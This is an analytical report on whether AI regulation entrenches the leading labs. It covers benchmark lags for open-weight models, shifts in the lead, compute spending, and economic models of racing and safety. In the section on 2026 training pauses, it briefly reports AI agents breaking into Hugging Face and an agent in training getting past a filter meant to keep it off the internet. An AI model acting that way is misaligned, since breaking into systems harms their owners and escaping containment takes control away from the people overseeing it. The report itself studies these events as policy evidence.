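Open-weight models are a useful test of whether challengers are keeping up, because most of their developers are challengers. Epoch AI at first estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or 7 points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it puts the lag at four months, or 8 points. At its usual rate of progress, the index takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points, so four months looks short for a gap of that size.

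The lag seems to have grown mostly before the rules began, judging by individual models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 34 days after the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag was 100 days for the best open-weight model of July 2025, from Alibaba, and 133 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. On this measure, it increased by about two months in the first half of 2025 and by about one month in the year after the EU duties began.

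The estimated lag varies by test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The general index may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since some evidence suggests that their developers train harder for the benchmarks.

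The gap in scores may matter less than what customers can do with the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If so, competition from open-weight models increased in 2026 even though their scores fell slightly further behind.

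Compliance costs are unlikely to explain the longer lag, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and bear few of those costs. A chip shortage, which American export controls make worse, is a more plausible explanation. But the Chinese developers didn't gain ground on the American leaders, as they should have if the rules had slowed those leaders by much.

#### Changes in the lead

GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for 100 days, and the 17 that had taken the lead by June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change at the top, even if the difference is well within the margin of error.

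In many of these changes, a company replaced its own model. The lead passed from one company to another three times in the year before the EU duties began and three times in the year after. The most recent of these shifts, from OpenAI to Anthropic in June 2026, depends on which edition of the index one uses. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

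OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the only companies to hold the lead between March 2023 and August 2026. They formed a closed group at the top well before the rules took effect, although each could still be overtaken by the other two. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with a score of 166, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164.

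By November, the ranking of the leading models depended on the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that those two models held the top two places on Epoch's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable beat Carbon in a programming test, 69.9 percent to 61.2, but lost to it in a business workflow test, 51.4 percent to 53.9. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark but thought it poor at software engineering.

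### The leaders' pace

The best available models have improved about as fast since the EU duties began in August 2025 as they did before. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties took effect, so its release is a convenient dividing line.

| Period | Rise in the highest score | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (o1-mini) to August 2025 (GPT-5) | 13.4 points | 14.8 points |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) to June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 points | 14.9 points |
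| August 2025 (GPT-5) to September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 points | 14.9 points |

The biggest change in pace came more than a year before the EU duties applied. Epoch AI found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

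Scores from late 2026 are harder to use because Epoch AI changed its statistical method on November 4, according to its *Our latest work*. Globaia gives a record score of 174, which would be well above trend, but it also puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in Epoch's September table. The two series can't simply be joined, though nothing in the newer one suggests that progress has slowed.

This matches the critics' prediction that the leaders would keep their pace, but it doesn't confirm their claim, because the same would happen under rules too weak to affect anyone. The data could also hide a moderate slowdown. Epoch's trend line is at 164.5 for mid-August 2026, and its likely range for a new record starts at 161.2. A law would have had to lower the leaders' scores by more than 3 points, nearly a quarter of a year's progress, before the result looked unusual.

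### The pauses of 2026

The clearest interruptions to training at OpenAI and Anthropic followed security incidents, not orders under these laws. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI said its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Amodei later said the main training of its next model was delayed by at least six weeks.

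OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had halted training of its newest models and would resume once it was confident of better safeguards. The length of that pause is unclear. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) puts the launch of OpenAI's next flagship on November 17, less than eight weeks after the announcement of the pause, but the company could have done much of that model's training before the pause.

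These delays are small on the scale of the index, and a company could stop training for over a month without visibly changing the trend. At 14 points a year, two weeks without any progress would mean a loss of about half a point, and six weeks about 1.6 points. The actual loss could be smaller, because researchers could prepare the next run while training is stopped.

The pauses suggest that the leading labs will sometimes slow themselves down, at least for a few weeks. They also set the labs back in a way that a disclosure law does not. Regulation may still have influenced the pauses, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, and both companies knew that stricter laws were under discussion.

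### Money and computing power

Scale economies are the main rival explanation for concentration at the frontier. A commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points to the cost of chips and to a feedback loop in which each new user brings more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. It also cites regulatory capture as a cause.

The spending figures favour the explanation based on scale. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Matching Anthropic's computing budget would therefore have taken about 90 times as much money in 2026 as in 2023. The $20 million compliance cost in the earlier example would have paid for about four and a half hours of Anthropic's computing in 2026.

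An entrant doesn't have to match a leading lab's whole computing budget, because some of it pays for serving customers. But revenue and investment are also very uneven across labs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded its computing costs by nearly $7 billion. Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round, one of the largest in European AI, would have paid Anthropic's computing bill for less than three weeks.

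The two leading start-ups are becoming more alike in their spending on computing. Anthropic's is growing about fourfold each year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by about a third every year. OpenAI would lose ground despite being an incumbent under the same laws, so Anthropic's rise may not be a gain from the regulation it supported.

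Computing power doesn't fully explain who is ahead. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but in August 2026 xAI's best model was still 6 points behind the leading model and 1 point behind Moonshot's. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier with far less computing power than the American leaders, partly by using more efficient methods and perhaps by training on American models' answers. Computing power seems to matter more for taking the lead than for staying close behind.

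### Why the figures can't isolate the effect of the law

The rules have been too light to test the stronger versions of the claim that regulation protects the leading labs. None requires a licence, which is the kind of rule most likely to delay a new entrant, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules until August 2026.

The rules are also too recent to have had much visible effect on entry. Investors and founders made the decisions behind the models of 2026 one to three years earlier. If SB 53 had persuaded an investor not to fund a new lab in early 2026, that lab might not have released a frontier model until 2027 or 2028 anyway. But companies knew the rules were coming and may have changed their plans before August 2025, so the "before" figures may already include some of the effect.

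Researchers also lack a good comparison group like the one Britain provided for studies of drug approval. The leading American labs all sell in both California and Europe, so researchers can't use any of them to see what would have happened without these laws. Chinese developers are mostly outside the rules, but they also have fewer chips, different investors and a government with its own AI rules.

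Other causes of progress changed over the same period. Computing budgets grew several times over, reinforcement learning became more important, and models began to do part of the research on their successors. If these changes alone would have sped up the leaders by 20 percent, and a law slowed them enough to cancel that out, the index would have risen at the same steady rate.

The $500 million revenue threshold could allow a better test once Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold, and check whether any had held back sales or moved business elsewhere to stay below it. But only a few companies train large enough models, and in some years none may have revenue near $500 million.

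## Whether fewer competitors would mean faster or slower progress

If the critics are right that regulation leaves fewer companies at the frontier, the remaining labs could speed up or slow down, because losing a rival changes how much a lab gains by hurrying. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether having fewer competitors raises or lowers that gain.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

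In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a firm with secure profits gains less from a new product than an outsider would, because the new product replaces one the firm already sells. Suppose a lab without rivals earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $2 billion a year to that lab's earnings, but $12 billion to those of a newcomer that could take the whole market. The argument depends on the profits being secure. If a rival is about to release the better model and take every customer, building it first is also worth $12 billion a year to the lab.

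A lab with fewer rivals is also under less pressure to release early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But a later release, like a licence to sell, need not delay training.

A smaller number of labs could also agree on a slowdown more easily, if antitrust law allowed the agreement. Three labs form only three pairs that have to trust each other, compared with 45 pairs among ten labs.

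### Reasons to expect faster progress

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with some protection from competition are good at innovation, because they can pay for research and expect to keep the rewards. A lab with fewer rivals would have more profit to reinvest, though by Arrow's argument it would have less reason to do so.

The survivors might also get the excluded companies' researchers and chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so doubling a lab's chips would make it about 1.4 times as fast. If ten equal labs became three with the same total number of chips, each would have 3.3 times as many and could work about 1.8 times as fast. The survivors would gain this speed only if chips were scarce, since otherwise they could have bought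 more anyway.

Fewer labs would duplicate less work. Ten labs that keep their results secret may run the same failed experiment ten times. But separate labs also try different ideas. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding an important new method in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is 66 percent with three labs and 97 percent with ten.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) counts against the pooling argument. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the same total is split among more firms. Merging firms would therefore slow the industry, even though each remaining firm would have more to spend. But giving every firm more resources always speeds up progress in the model, so a rule that removed rivals and also freed up money for the remaining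 firms would have opposing effects on the speed of progress.

### The inverted U

Both Arrow and Schumpeter may be right, for different industries. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins after the cost of capital, with thinner margins indicating tougher competition.

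Patents rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The fitted curve peaks at an average margin of about 5 percent. An industry with a 10 percent margin would produce about 36 percent fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1 percent margin would produce about 31 percent fewer.

Successful innovation can weaken competition, which would distort the comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the result was not statistically significant because the sample was smaller.

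They explain the curve by how far apart the firms are. Suppose an industry has two firms, and a firm one step ahead earns $100 million while the one behind earns nothing.

| | Gentle competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm earns when they are level | $40 million | $10 million |
| What a level firm gains by pulling ahead | $60 million | $90 million |
| What a firm that is behind gains by catching up | $40 million | $10 million |

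Fierce competition makes close rivals innovate more, because they want to escape it, but it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to hurry and tend to stay even, so more competition mostly speeds up innovation. Once competition is fierce, though, one firm soon pulls ahead, and more competition mostly discourages the other.

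#### Three labs and ten

"Competition" in this model means the degree to which two firms fail to collude, so the model doesn't predict what happens when ten firms become three. Applying it to AI takes some judgement. Three similarly capable labs competing for the same customers have a strong reason to pull ahead, and could progress as fast as ten. If they had instead settled into comfortable market shares, a new competitor would speed them up.

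A field of ten firms probably contains a few close rivals at the top and several followers with little to gain from catching up. Removing the followers would have little effect on how hard the leaders compete, but removing all but one of the leaders would have a large effect.

The evidence fits AI imperfectly in two ways. In the model, a leader never innovates, because its follower automatically copies its previous technology, but frontier labs often replace their own best AI models. And a lab that spends most of its income on research would have a thin margin, so it could count as facing fierce competition under the study's measure even if it had hardly any rivals.

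### Caution in a race

Some models of AI races address how careful developers are, which is related to speed but not the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Its key assumption is that a team can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner whose safety level is 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of success and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

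If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the range of possible capabilities, and e is how much a team minds another one winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, three teams choose a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Ten teams choose one tenth, and the chance is 90 percent.

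If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Teams behind the second have no effect. This version is closer to AI today, since outsiders test released models and publish the scores, although labs also have unreleased models.

More teams don't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

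The model does not include time, so more caution slows progress only if caution takes time, which it need not. In Gan's paper on safety research, a single lab can take computing power for safety from its customers instead of from capability research, so each new capability still arrives on its original date. In an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51 percent. A lab with few rivals could do this more easily, because customers unhappy with slower service would have fewer alternatives, so the field could become more careful without slowing down.

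### When two firms choose to slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

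If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer stable, and they can settle at the speed of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race only loses its lead. The middle range runs from

(1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.0 on the model's scale of danger. So even a field of two can be stuck in a race, which limits the argument that a few labs will find it easy to agree.

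In this model, a leader may stop and wait for its rival to catch up so that both can then slow down together. It won't do this if it is already too far ahead of safety research, and a wide gap between the firms makes waiting less attractive. A close rival can therefore help the leader slow down, which is the opposite of its effect in most of the other models.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, that firm can secretly race while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research, gaining a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond.

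### Two, three or more labs

The most direct estimate of how the number of labs affects speed comes from a second paper by the same economist, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The paper models the period between an AI that automates the programming side of AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all the labs share.

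| Labs | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

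where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The required reduction is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Each added lab is another competitor to take the prize from, and it leaves every lab counting a smaller part of the common danger as its own.

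The formula gives about 18 percent for ten labs, but labs already move at maximum speed when there are four. Cutting the field from ten labs to four would therefore not change their speed. Cutting it to three would add 3.4 months, and going from three to two would add nearly ten more.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the result also depends on assuming that the total danger stays the same however many labs share it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the required reduction for ten labs falls to about 5.4 percent, below the figure for three. Each of the ten labs would then move more slowly than each of the three, because a lab with nine rivals has a smaller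 chance of winning the prize and gains less by hurrying.

The model also assumes that each remaining lab's chips stay the same when a rival leaves. If the two remaining labs instead split the third lab's chips and kept their research share at 11 percent, the period would last about 25 months, still well above 18. Making the contest half as decisive, with all three labs competing, would lengthen the period to 29.4 months. In this model, reducing the reward for being first slows progress more than removing a competitor does.

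### A close rival or a distant follower

This example uses invented numbers to consider pressure from rivals and the pooling of chips together. In a market of ten labs, Labs A and B are almost level and the other eight are far behind. Lab A can finish its next model in 12 months, or in nine if it spends an extra $3 billion. Finishing early would bring in $1 billion from existing customers and save $4 billion in sales that B would otherwise take. The other eight labs' models are too weak to attract those customers.

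| Companies the rule removes | What A gains by hurrying | Does A hurry? | Time to A's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | Yes | 9 months |
| The eight distant followers | $5 billion | Yes | 9 months |
| B, the close rival | $1 billion | No | 12 months |

If A also took over some of the followers' chips and had a fifth more computing power for research, it would finish in about 8.2 months under the square-root assumption. Excluding distant followers could therefore speed up the frontier slightly. Excluding B would slow it by three months, unless A took over B's chips. If those chips doubled A's computing power for research, A would finish in about 8.5 months even without the extra spending. But with no close rival, A would have less reason to use the chips for research instead of serving customers.

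Rules that make entry expensive mainly keep out companies that are still catching up, so in the short run they would probably leave the leaders' pace about the same, as the critics expect. The effect could change over a few years, because followers don't always stay behind. Meta halved its distance from the leader between August 2025 and August 2026. A rule that excluded Meta in 2025, when it was a distant follower, would have left the leader without a much closer rival a year later.

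It is also unclear how far behind a company must be before it stops mattering. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are known, only the second-place team affects the winner. In Gan's contest, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5, so the rival still has a 29 percent chance of winning a two-lab race. If customers switch as easily as that implies, even a lab a year behind puts some pressure on the leader, and removing it would slow the leader a little.
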